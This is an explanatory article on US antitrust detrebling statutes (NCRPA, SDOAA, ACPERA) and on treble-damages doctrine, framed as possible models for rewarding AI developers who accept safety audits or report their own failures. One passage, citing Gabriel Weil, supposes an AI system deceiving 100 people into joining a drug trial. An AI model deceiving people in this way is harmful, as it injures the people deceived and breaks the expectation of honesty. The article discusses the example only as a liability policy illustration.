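# Detrebling laws as models for rewarding AI safety compliance

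## Treble damages and the laws that reduce them

Treble damages are three times the loss that a plaintiff proves in court. In the United States, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust damages case gets them automatically. Since 1984 Congress has encouraged certain conduct by making exceptions for defendants who register a research or production joint venture, develop technical standards in the open, or confess to a cartel and help its victims. A defendant who meets the conditions pays the actual loss instead of three times that amount, which lawyers call detrebling. A legislature could in principle offer AI developers a similar bargain, with smaller awards for those who submit to safety audits or report their own failures. Detrebling removes only the extra damages that the antitrust remedy adds, so the value of such an offer depends on how that remedy works.

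### What a winning plaintiff collects

The private remedy comes from section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914. Anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation may sue in federal court and "shall recover threefold the damages by him sustained" (*Suits by persons injured*, U.S. Code, 2024). The plaintiff also recovers the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge must triple the damages, and a defendant who wins does not recover attorney's fees from the plaintiff.

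The rule predates the Clayton Act and first appeared in the Sherman Act of 1890, the original federal antitrust statute. Congress later set up the Antitrust Modernization Commission to review the antitrust laws, and the Commission reported in 2007. According to *Civil and Criminal Remedies*, a chapter of that report, the debate in 1890 was between double and treble damages, and nobody seriously proposed single damages. The Commission listed five purposes for the multiplier: to deter violations, to punish them, to strip violators of their gains, to compensate victims in full, and to give victims a reason to sue where the government lacks the resources to.

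Deterrence is the only one of these purposes that implies a specific multiplier. Suppose a price-fixing scheme earns its members $100 million, all of it from overcharged customers, and the customers have a 50 percent chance of catching it and winning. Under single damages the members expect to pay $50 million, so the scheme is profitable. Judge Frank Easterbrook told the Commission at a 2005 hearing that, as a general rule, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of a successful case. The right multiplier is therefore two if that probability is 50 percent, and three if it is one in three. Douglas Ginsburg, when he ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, estimated that no more than 10 percent of cartels were discovered, which would call for a multiplier of at least ten. The rule gives a multiplier of about one for conduct that nobody hides.

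A plaintiff may wait many years between the injury and the judgment, but section 4 allows interest only from the day the plaintiff serves the complaint, and only after the judge has considered whether either side stalled or acted in bad faith. Congress added that provision in 1980, and the Commission found that no reported decision awarded interest under it in the next 26 years. Robert Lande, a law professor who testified to the Commission, argued that "treble" damages amount to roughly single damages after accounting for the missing interest and the harm to buyers whom high prices drove away. If Lande is right, cutting treble damages to single damages would undercompensate victims. The NCRPA, the joint-venture statute, partly answers this objection by adding interest, normally from the date of injury, to the reduced award.

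### One defendant, the whole award

Antitrust defendants face joint and several liability as well as treble damages, so a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of the wrongdoers. If three firms fix prices and cause their customers a proven loss of $100 million, the court trebles the loss to $300 million, and the customers may collect all of it from any one firm, even one that made only a fifth of the sales.

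A firm that pays the whole award cannot recover a share from the other conspirators, as the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). A construction company had sued Texas Industries, a concrete producer in New Orleans, for fixing prices with firms unnamed in the complaint. Texas Industries learned during the case who the alleged partners were, and asked the court to make them contribute if it lost. Supporters of contribution argued that firms that broke the law together should share the bill, and that a defendant with a right to contribution would seek out the other culprits. Opponents replied that the risk of having to pay for everybody deterred firms from joining cartels. The Court did not choose between these arguments. It reasoned that Congress meant treble damages to punish and deter wrongdoers, not to ease their liability, and that nothing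 in the antitrust statutes gave courts power to create a right of contribution, so any change was up to Congress.

Settlements increase the risk. In an example from *Civil and Criminal Remedies*, the largest of three price-fixers, with half the market, settles before trial for $80 million. The court trebles the damages to $300 million and then subtracts the settlement, so the two smaller firms owe $220 million, which the plaintiff may collect from either. Every defendant therefore has a reason to settle early for a small sum, and the last one to hold out may pay for the others, whatever part it played. The Commission thought this combination of rules "fundamentally unfair" and proposed subtracting the settling firm's market share of the trebled damages, here $150 million, whenever that was larger than the settlement. It left joint and several liability in place.

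*Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the two rules combine for a company deciding whether to confess to a cartel. Victims almost always sue once they learn of a cartel, so confessing exposes the company to three times the damage that the entire conspiracy caused. If the company were promised only single damages, it would still be liable for every other member's sales.

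### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

How much a defendant fears treble damages also depends on how easily a plaintiff can prove a violation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts have long read to mean only unreasonable restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) that a restraint can be unreasonable in two ways. A few kinds of agreement, nearly always between competitors, are illegal per se because they always or almost always restrict competition and cut output. These include price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, which courts condemn without examining their actual effects. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, by assessing their actual effect on competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a defined market. If the plaintiff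 succeeds, the defendant must show how the agreement helps competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Competitors who pool their research or write a technical standard together can usually make a respectable argument that the rule of reason permits it. But they cannot be sure in advance that a court will agree, and if it does not, they pay triple damages. Business groups told the Commission that this risk discourages useful cooperation. The Commission found the concern reasonable in theory but received no actual cases or evidence of systematic over-deterrence.

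### What a detrebling statute changes

Detrebling laws reduce treble damages to single damages for defendants who meet stated conditions. If the proven loss is $100 million, the defendant's exposure falls from $300 million to $100 million, and the victim is still entitled to recover the full loss.

That last point separates detrebling from other ways of limiting a defendant's liability. Immunity bars the claim, so the victim gets nothing. An affirmative defense, such as an expired deadline for suing, has the same result if the defendant proves it. A damages cap limits the award regardless of the size of the loss, so a $30 million cap would leave the same victim $70 million out of pocket. All of these can leave the victim to bear some or all of the loss, whereas a detrebling law reduces the part of the award that exceeds the loss.

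Under detrebling, plaintiffs lose the extra $200 million, which helps compensate them for the risk of bringing a hard case. Without it, fewer may sue, and a violator who isn't sued pays no damages, whatever the multiplier. Lande warned the Commission that abolishing treble damages in rule-of-reason cases "could effectively destroy" private enforcement in those cases.

Three statutes matter most here:

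- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which dates from 1984 and took in production ventures in 1993, limits recovery against a joint venture that has notified the government to actual damages, interest and reasonable attorney's fees, in the summary by the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission.
- The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 (SDOAA) extended the same limit to organizations that develop voluntary technical standards, as the amended text in the U.S. Code shows.
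- The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), also in the U.S. Code, limits what victims can recover from a leniency applicant, the first cartel member to confess to the Antitrust Division, if that firm also helps them with their lawsuit.

ACPERA departs slightly from the plain definition because it also frees the confessing firm from joint and several liability. Victims must recover the rest of their loss from the other cartel members, so they are fully compensated only if those members can pay. The Export Trading Company Act, a related law outside the three, allows only actual damages for conduct covered by a government certificate of review.

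Deterrence theory gives some support to discounts for openness. A joint venture that has filed a public notice is easy to find, so there is little need to multiply damages to make up for concealment. A discount for a cartel member that confesses is harder to justify, because the firm has already benefited from secrecy for as long as the cartel lasted. That discount has to be justified by the evidence it produces against the other members and the distrust it creates among firms that might otherwise trust one another.

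The Commission considered and rejected three ways of limiting plaintiffs to single damages: for all conduct done in public, for all rule-of-reason cases, and at the trial judge's discretion. It reasoned that an open joint venture can conceal a cartel. The line between per se and rule-of-reason conduct is hard to write into a statute, and rule-of-reason conduct can do as much damage as price fixing. Giving judges discretion would lead to longer trials and inconsistent results. Two of the commissioners, Dennis Carlton and Deborah Garza, would still have lowered the multiplier for open conduct. Part of the majority's objection was that the parties would fight over which multiplier applied. A statute that ties the discount to a filed document has an advantage here, because a court can at least check whether the document exists and what it covers.

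### A discount needs a multiplier

Detrebling works only where the award would otherwise exceed the loss. If the multiplier is *m* and the proven loss is *L*, cutting the award to single damages saves the defendant (*m* − 1) × *L*. That is twice the loss in antitrust, where *m* is three, and nothing where *m* is one.

Most claims over harm from an AI system would start with single damages, meaning compensation with no multiplier. Under ordinary negligence law, someone can recover this by proving that a developer's carelessness caused an injury. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter, require more than carelessness. The prevailing American rule, as stated by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), reserves them for outrageous conduct such as gross negligence, willfulness or reckless indifference to others. Even when punitive damages are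 awarded, they usually bring the total to less than twice the compensation. In *Exxon*, the Court cut the punitive award over an oil spill to an amount equal to compensation, citing studies of thousands of verdicts in which the median punitive award was smaller than the compensatory one.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that punitive damages probably wouldn't be awarded often for AI harm, because most plaintiffs are unlikely to be able to prove malice or recklessness. Weil would change the law so that punitive damages could follow ordinary negligence, or even liability without fault, when a small accident reveals that a much larger one was possible. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying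 the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would collect another $20 million in punitive damages. Total damages would be 201 times the loss, which would give a developer a strong incentive to qualify for a reduction.

This proposal is not current law, though Weil thinks state courts could adopt it and legislatures could enact it. Until a court or legislature adopts a rule like it, AI developers can benefit from reduced damages only where a multiplier already applies. These areas include antitrust, which is relevant because AI companies that cooperate on safety are competitors making agreements with each other. They also include aggravated misconduct and any statutes that provide for multiple damages. Elsewhere, a legislature would have to enact a multiplier before it could offer to remove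 it, which would raise the liability of every developer that does not comply. It could instead cut awards below single damages, but victims would then receive less than full compensation, and the law would be a cap or a partial immunity.

Third-party audits and self-reporting are both candidates for such a reward. In a third-party audit, a body that the developer does not control examines the developer's safety practices or models, ideally before anyone has been hurt. In self-reporting, the developer discloses its own failure or violation, which an outsider might never have found. An audit is closer to the notice that a joint venture files at the outset, and self-reporting is closer to a cartel member's confession, though both comparisons are loose. A joint venture's notice describes a plan, and nobody has to vouch for the plan's safety. A cartel member seeking leniency has co-conspirators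 to give evidence against, whereas a developer reporting a fault in its own model may have none.

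## Registered research and production joint ventures

The NCRPA began as the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 and took its present name in 1993, when Congress extended it to cover production as well as research. Competitors who want the act's limit on damages must tell the government who they are and what they plan to do together.

### Why Congress acted

In the early 1980s American manufacturers were losing ground abroad. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) quotes a House report of November 1983 that put the US share of the world's technology at about 75 percent a decade earlier and about 50 percent at the time, and said it might be 30 percent ten years later. Japan worried legislators most. Its trade ministry could approve a joint research project and exempt the participants from Japanese antitrust law. In 1980 and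 1981 the Japanese government also launched two publicly funded programs to take the lead in computer hardware (Williamson, 2010, *How Do Research Joint Ventures Exploit Government R&D Programs*).

Supporters of a new law argued that American companies could not respond in kind because they feared treble damages. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties over a pooled research program. The evidence for this was thin. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, found that no court had ever held joint research and development unlawful, and that the Justice Department had never challenged a pure research venture. Department officials told Congress that legal uncertainty was deterring ventures, but they could not name one it had stopped.

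The best available example was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company in Austin, Texas, with more than twenty corporate shareholders, including Boeing, Kodak and Control Data. After it formed, a prominent plaintiffs' law firm threatened the participants with an antitrust suit, and the founders reported that many companies had hesitated to join. The fear was real, but it did not stop the shareholders from investing $600 million in MCC, which employed 260 scientists and was one of the largest research ventures in the country. Morron (1985), in *The Administration's Legislation*, lists fear of antitrust suits as only one of several explanations offered at the time for slow innovation, along with falling savings and government interference in the market.

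Congress's judiciary committees considered ten bills in eighteen months, and the House and Senate passed their versions by 417 to 0 and 97 to 0. The American Bar Association wanted single damages for joint research without any notification, while some law professors opposed single damages altogether because they thought antitrust law was already permissive toward joint research. Congress adopted neither position. The House and Senate negotiators of the final text wrote that the change was "not to be regarded as a precedent" for removing treble damages elsewhere. They considered joint research a special case because it faced foreign competition, its legal risks were hard to assess, and the prospect of highly speculative damages discouraged potential members. Congress has nevertheless extended single damages three times since.

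The 1993 extension responded to a newer worry that foreign firms were better than American ones at turning inventions into products, including those invented in the United States. In the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, Congress found that businesses may have been wrong to think that antitrust law hindered useful cooperation, but that clarifying the law would still help.

### Which ventures and which conduct qualify

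The current text of the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly, as any group of activities that two or more persons undertake for certain purposes. These purposes range from theoretical study and experiments, through basic engineering techniques and prototypes, to producing and testing a product, process or service. They also include collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information. The members need not form a company, and the Act sets no limit on how many competitors may take part or how much of the market they may hold. Congress's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* covered only the research purposes. It excluded production and marketing, except of patents, trade secrets and other proprietary information that came out of the research.

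The definition leaves out conduct that could turn a venture into a cartel:

- Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, or about production outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably requires it.
- Agreeing on how members market or distribute any product. Members may still distribute the venture's own output among themselves and license the patents and trade secrets it generates.
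- Dividing a market with a competitor.
- Controlling what members produce outside the venture.
- Restricting members' other research, or the sale and licensing of inventions from outside the venture, beyond what is reasonably necessary to stop misuse of the venture's secrets.
- Producing in existing facilities, unless the product or technology is new.

A final catch-all excludes other restrictions on what members do, alone or together, that the venture does not reasonably require.

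Ordinary antitrust law governs whatever the definition excludes. Suppose three chipmakers jointly develop a new manufacturing process, build a plant to use it, and agree on the price each will charge for the chips. The development work and the plant qualify, but the price agreement falls outside the definition, so a court could hold it illegal per se and treble the damages.

Production ventures must meet two further conditions to get the damages limit. Their principal production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Everyone who controls a member must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in production ventures as well as its own people. In its instructions to Antitrust Division staff, *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, the Department of Justice counts treaties and trade agreements as part of a country's law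 and concludes that most countries qualify.

### How a venture registers

Registration is optional, and any member can register the venture. The members have 90 days after signing a written agreement to notify the Justice Department and the FTC simultaneously. According to the Department of Justice's guide *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, the filing consists of a letter, a draft of the public notice, and the name of someone with authority to approve the final wording. A research venture's letter gives the members' names and addresses and the venture's nature and objectives. A production venture's letter also gives the nationality of its members and of whoever controls them, and the location of its main facilities.

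The members decide how much detail to give in the notification, but the congressional negotiators thought a phrase like "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" would be too vague to count. A vague notification is also risky if the members are later sued, because the damages limit covers only conduct within the notification's scope, and the judge will compare the conduct with the notification.

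The government then has 30 days, until May 1 in this example, to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the official journal of federal agencies. The notice names the members and describes their planned work in general terms. The members see it first and have two working days to object. If they and the Antitrust Division cannot agree on the wording, they can withdraw the notification before publication, but then it gives them no protection.

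Protection begins on the day the notice is published, or when the 30 days run out if it has not been published by then. It applies to lawsuits filed after that. The Act does not separately require the conduct to have come later, so on its wording the limit would also apply to a suit filed in June over something the venture did in February, before protection began.

A registered venture must report changes in its membership and work. If a new member joins on July 1, the venture must notify both agencies by September 29. Wright explains that missing this deadline ends the protection for every member, including the original ones. If the venture fails to report a new kind of work, that work is exposed to treble damages, but the work already disclosed is unaffected.

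The public can see only the published notice. The rest of the filing is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and so is anything the agencies learn while investigating the venture for antitrust violations. The agencies may release such material only in a legal proceeding, under a protective order. In a lawsuit, a defendant may prove that it filed and that the notice was published, but only to claim the Act's limit on damages. Neither side may use the agencies' response to the filing as evidence for or against an antitrust claim, so a defendant cannot present the government's failure to object as approval.

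The agencies do not approve the ventures. Carlos Moorhead, a congressman who spoke for the 1984 bill, called their role "purely ministerial". Antitrust Division staff read each notification for signs of an antitrust problem and may open a preliminary inquiry if they find one, but the Department of Justice instructs them to publish the notice either way. Nobody inspects the venture or checks afterwards that it did what it described. Companies that want the government's view of a plan can separately request a business review letter, in which the Division states whether it intends to sue. In 1985 it cleared a research venture among all four U.S. manufacturers of centrifugal pumps, which had hired an independent contractor to run the work and chosen directors with no say over prices or marketing. The Division still reserved the right to sue if the venture turned out to harm competition.

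The reward therefore goes to disclosure alone, and the NCRPA offers no model for writing a safety standard or finding somebody to apply it.

### What filing adds

Every qualifying venture gets two benefits from the Act, whether or not it files. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, in both state and federal antitrust cases. A defendant that substantially wins can also recover its legal costs if the claim, or the way the plaintiff litigated it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". Ordinary antitrust defendants have no such right. The House first voted to award fees routinely to whichever side won, but Congress settled on the narrower rule to avoid discouraging good-faith suits.

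Filing adds only the damages limit. Suppose a registered venture breaks the law and a customer proves that it lost $100 million six years before the judgment. Without the registration, the court would award $300 million. With it, the customer recovers the $100 million plus interest from the date of injury, at the rate that federal law sets for unpaid court judgments. If that rate is 4 percent, compounded annually, the award comes to about $127 million. The customer recovers its attorney's fee in both cases. The defendants save about $173 million, compared with the $200 million they would save without the interest rule. At 4 percent, the single award would take 28 years to reach $300 million. The judge can withhold some or all of the interest if awarding it would be unjust.

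The Act also limits recovery under state antitrust statutes to actual damages, interest and costs when the conduct falls within a notification, so a plaintiff cannot recover multiplied damages by suing under state law instead. The same limit applies when a state attorney general sues under federal law on behalf of residents.

The Act does not change joint and several liability, so the customer in the example could still collect the whole $127 million from one member. The Justice Department can still investigate and sue. A venture loses the damages limit for conduct that violates a court order from an earlier antitrust case against it.

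### How many ventures have registered

Wright counted thirty-two ventures registered by the end of January 1986, fifteen of which appeared to be older than the Act. Most worked in traditional fields such as steel, concrete and truck transmissions. New registrations rose almost every year until 1995, then fell steeply. In a preliminary draft, Williamson, an economist at the Justice Department, counted 1,343 filings up to August 2009. Standards bodies had made 260 of them since 2004, and other ventures made the remaining 1,083, or roughly 44 a year.

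These totals cover only registered ventures, so they do not show what share of eligible ventures register. Williamson had no evidence on how registered and unregistered ventures differ.

Link and colleagues tried to explain why filings fell after 1995. They modeled the number of new ventures listed in the Federal Register each month from March 1985 to December 1998, using factors that included the U.S. trade balance in advanced technology, the share of industry's research budget spent on development, industrial production and the number of mergers. Filings fell when the trade balance improved, which fits the idea that companies cooperate when foreign rivals press them. A statistical test found a break in December 1991, after which filings responded far more strongly to the trade balance. Earlier that year, the Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department scheme that subsidized industrial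 research, had made its first awards.

On this account, filings fell after 1995 because both influences weakened. American firms' share of world high-technology markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998, and the program's budget dropped from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998.

The Act was in force in every month Link and colleagues studied, so their data cannot establish their conclusion that it was working as intended by giving firms a favorable setting in which to respond to foreign competition. They also counted filings rather than ventures formed, and had no figures for what the ventures spent or achieved. The study better supports the conclusion that trade pressure and subsidies can substantially change the number of filings while the promise of single damages stays the same. The 1993 extension cannot explain the break in filings, which came before it.

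Williamson examined 171 venture contracts from the filings. Government money supported 55 of the ventures. More than a third of the unsubsidized ventures, but few of those funded by the Advanced Technology Program, gave members some right to send staff to one another's sites, which is how unwritten know-how passes between firms. Some ventures existed mainly to share costs. Those that shared knowledge tended to bring together firms with complementary skills more often than direct competitors. Such partnerships generally raise fewer antitrust concerns, so some of the registered ventures may have needed little protection.

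### The damages limit in court

Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, searched for court decisions fifteen years after the original Act and found none that applied either version, though a handful mentioned the Act in passing. Dougherty saw a circular problem in which lawyers avoid relying on the Act because no court has interpreted it, and courts cannot interpret it until lawyers raise it. A simpler possibility is that few people sue research ventures.

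One of the cases on Dougherty's list did involve a registered venture. Eight computer manufacturers formed the Open Software Foundation in 1988 to develop a version of the Unix operating system that would compete with one from AT&T and Sun Microsystems. In 1989 the foundation invited bids for security software and chose SecureWare over its rival Addamax. Addamax sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment in 1991. It claimed that the manufacturers had combined their buying power in the foundation and forced suppliers to sell below the market price, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts in *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (1995).

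The judge dismissed the claims of per se illegality but let the rule-of-reason claims continue. The two sides then agreed to try causation and damages first. For this stage the judge assumed that the defendants had broken the law. After a 12-day trial, the judge found that they had not been a material cause of Addamax's losses. Addamax had entered a risky market late, against AT&T, with a product that was too expensive and too complex. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld that finding in *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (1998). It mentioned the foundation's registration only to say that it had "no direct importance" for the issues in the appeal.

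Because the courts awarded no damages, detrebling never came into play. They never had to decide whether the foundation's notification covered joint software purchases, the question that would have mattered most had Addamax won. The appeals court also did not need the Act's rule-of-reason provision, because it relied on ordinary precedent, under which a joint venture that makes a real product is rarely illegal per se. Registration did not spare the defendants more than seven years of litigation.

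### Whether the protection was needed

*Addamax* fits the main objection to the Act, which is that it protects conduct that was rarely at risk. Wright argued that the Act largely restated existing law. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, told the Senate that the difficulty of managing joint ventures, not antitrust law, discouraged businesses from forming them. In an early survey of economists, 85 percent expected the Act to increase joint research, but the most common view was that the increase would be tiny.

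Before 1984, joint developers faced legal trouble mainly over side agreements. Kodak agreed to work with General Electric on a new camera flash only if General Electric told no other camera maker about it. In 1979 a federal appeals court found that General Electric had kept the device off the market for two years to suit Kodak, and that a jury could reasonably call the arrangement an illegal restraint. The government also sued the major car makers over a joint program to develop pollution controls that regulations required. It alleged that they had reason to go slow, partly because the program had no deadline, and the case ended in a court-supervised settlement. An agreement to go slow inside a registered venture might well fall within the venture's notification, and victims of the agreement would then collect only single damages.

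Defenders of the Act can reply that even a mistaken fear of treble damages stops useful projects, and that removing it costs victims little. If a company's lawyer sees a 5 percent chance of losing a case over a $100 million loss, the expected cost is $15 million with treble damages and about $6.3 million under the Act. Filing a letter to get that reduction costs almost nothing. Victims who win still recover their loss, and if research ventures seldom harm anyone, few victims will forgo the extra money.

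Both sides of this argument assume that lawsuits against research ventures are rare. If they are, as the evidence up to 1999 suggests, the Act does little good or harm. The harm could be greater if single damages deter people from suing over violations that nobody else will pursue. Wright feared this, and suggested that Congress limit the size and duration of registered ventures, have the agencies screen very large ones when they file, and require members to state the efficiency gains they expect. Congress adopted none of these ideas when it widened the Act in 1993.

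Competitors have reasons to sue besides treble damages. Chrysler challenged a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, won some concessions, and dropped the case a day before announcing a similar venture with Mitsubishi. Customers who each lose a small amount have no such motive, and they are the plaintiffs most likely to need treble damages as an incentive to sue.

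## Standards bodies under the 2004 Act

A technical standard can shut a product out of its market, and the product's competitors often help write the standard. When Congress extended the NCRPA's damages limit to standards bodies in 2004, it had in mind a case in which a nonprofit engineering society faced treble damages because volunteers had misused its name.

### The boiler case

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes, with volunteers from industry and government doing much of the work, according to Justice Blackmun's majority opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). Its boiler code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.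 McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel's rival device, which included a time delay.

John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it alone by treating the reply as unofficial. Hardin wrote that a cutoff with a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote back that the code did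 not forbid time delays, but customers stayed wary. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only its lawsuit.

The other defendants settled for $800,000, and the jury in ASME's trial put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the settlements and trebled the remaining $2.5 million, so ASME owed $7.5 million, as Judge Lumbard recorded for the appeals court. Trebling the loss before subtracting the settlements, as in the earlier settlement example, would have produced $9.1 million. ASME's annual budget was a little over $12 million. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability but ordered a new trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that ASME was liable. Texas A&M University's case study *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp.* reports that a second jury put the loss at only $1.1 million,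 or $3.3 million after trebling. By then the lawyers were claiming more than $4 million in fees, and the case settled for $4.75 million.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor intended to gain from it. The majority held it liable because Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that an outsider would reasonably take the letter for ASME's own view. Blackmun reasoned that a standards body liable only for acts it had approved would do best to know as little as possible about its volunteers. He added that only ASME could take systematic steps to control them, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to. Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to "potentially crippling liability".

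ASME tightened its procedures afterwards by requiring five people instead of two to review each interpretation, publishing its replies to unusual inquiries, and making staff and committee volunteers sign a pledge on conflicts of interest.

### The argument for relief

In 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use privately written standards in place of their own where practicable. Private bodies took over work that agencies had done without antitrust risk, and they wanted some of the same protection. Besides Hydrolevel's case, the House Judiciary Committee's report *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003) cited a suit against the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM). The Environmental Protection Agency had asked ASTM for new ways to assess old underground storage tanks, and ASTM's standard raised the number of approved methods from one to four. Opponents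 of the standard sued after taking part in ASTM's process for six years. The parties settled under seal in 2002.

James Shannon, president of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), told the House Judiciary Committee's hearing of the same name (2003) that standards bodies had become "pattern defendants", whom lawyers routinely add to suits between competitors. Shannon once asked a plaintiff what the NFPA had done wrong, and the plaintiff said it had done nothing. The plaintiff's lawyer said they needed a defendant with deep pockets. They dropped the NFPA from the suit, but by then its defense had cost more than $200,000.

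These examples are better evidence that lawsuits are expensive than that damages are excessive. No court had found the NFPA liable, and Congress found the likelihood of liability "remote in most cases" (Congressional Record, 2004). A standards body that nearly always wins saves little directly from a lower damages multiplier, but detrebling reduces the damages a plaintiff can threaten and therefore the settlement value of a nuisance suit. The Act also let standards bodies recover their legal costs on the terms that already applied to joint ventures.

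### What a standards body must do

The U.S. Congress's *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (SDOAA) became law on June 22 of that year. It covers organizations that develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures with five attributes: openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The procedures must be consistent with the 1998 version of Circular A-119, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to use private standards. Congress's findings spell out what these principles require:

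- The body notifies everyone it knows the work will affect, and lets them take part.
- No single interest group dominates.
- Anyone can readily get essential information about proposed and final standards.
- The participants consider all views and objections, and reach substantial agreement on every material point.
- Anyone who loses an argument can appeal.

The circular adds the condition that owners of any patents the standard needs must agree to license them without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable royalty. Consortia and special interest groups that lack these attributes fall outside the Act, as the lawyer Richard Taffet (2005) noted in *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*.

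The protected activities include developing, revising and interpreting a standard, so they would cover a letter like Hardin's. They also include conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or process meets the standard. The Act excludes price-fixing, dividing a market with a competitor, and exchanging cost, price or sales information that the work does not reasonably require.

As with joint ventures, only the damages limit depends on filing (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Implements the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, 2004). To qualify for that limit, a standards body must file within 90 days of starting an activity and include documents showing the activity's nature and scope.

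The House Judiciary Committee preferred notification to certification because certification would require continuous monitoring and might lead the agencies to misapply the law. An FTC attorney said that the agencies would leave challenges to private plaintiffs, according to the law firm Venable's *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004). A standards body may therefore learn whether it qualifies only after somebody sues it. If the judge finds that one group dominated its committees, the body loses the limit on damages in that suit.

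### Why participating companies are left out

If the Act had been in force in 1971 and ASME had filed under it, ASME would have owed $2.5 million plus interest on the first jury's figures, instead of $7.5 million. Hydrolevel would surely have disputed whether a procedure that let Hardin answer alone counted as due process. McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages, no matter how good ASME's procedures were.

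The exclusion appears twice in Congress's amended text. The definition of a standards organization leaves out "the parties participating" in it, in a sentence that was not in the bill the House committee approved. A separate provision preserves the full liability of anyone who takes part directly in the offending activity, is not a full-time employee of the organization, and works in or for a business likely to benefit directly. That provision does not cover a university engineer with no commercial stake, but the engineer probably faces treble damages too, because the damages limit applies only to claims against the organization itself.

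Congress drew the line there because it found that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations. A company whose competitor fails the standard may benefit a great deal. This reasoning is in tension with *Hydrolevel*, where the majority pointed out that ASME did benefit from its codes, through publication fees, prestige and influence. The majority also relied on ASME's power to prevent abuse, which does not depend on its motive. Single damages give a standards body less incentive to supervise its volunteers, although the Act partly makes up for this by requiring fair procedures in exchange.

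The exclusion preserves the deterrent for companies, which may be tempted to manipulate standards. If an executive rigs a committee vote, the employer can still owe three times the loss, and a plaintiff has more reason to sue the company than the standards body. But the exclusion also denies relief to honest participants. Venable reported significant criticism on this point, since companies and volunteers supply the data and expertise that a standard needs and remain exposed to baseless suits.

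The result is odd because members of joint ventures are liable only for single damages. A company therefore risks lower damages in a closed research venture than on an open standards committee with an appeals process. It cannot simply relabel the committee as a joint venture, because the definition excludes most agreements about what members make or sell outside the venture.

### Filings and the consumer's place

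The Congressional Budget Office expected few filings. In *The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, Matthew Topic (2007) counted 297 notices in the Federal Register as of March 2007. They came from organizations as different as ASTM International, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and a foundation that writes standards for forklift trucks. Topic's search included supplements to earlier filings, which may explain why the total exceeds Williamson's later count of 260. Topic found no case that had decided whether a particular body qualified under the Act, and therefore none that had applied the damages limit.

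Topic's main concern was that companies might agree on a standard that suits them and leave buyers no alternative. An electronic format might be better for users, for example, but less profitable for every manufacturer on the committee. Companies may also settle on a standard too early to avoid the cost of competing to improve the product. Topic therefore argued that courts should deny the Act's protection to bodies that leave consumers out when their participation matters. It matters especially for standards that make products work together, and for quality standards where companies with market power agree not to sell anything that falls short. Seals of approval are less of a concern because buyers can ignore them.

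The Act never mentions consumers. Topic drew the requirement from the OMB circular and from testimony by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies. But ANSI's witness said only that the affected groups "may include" consumers, which is weak support for a legal duty. A body could satisfy the words "balance of interests" with manufacturers, installers and industrial customers. The text leaves the courts to decide whether a body must also include someone to represent the public.

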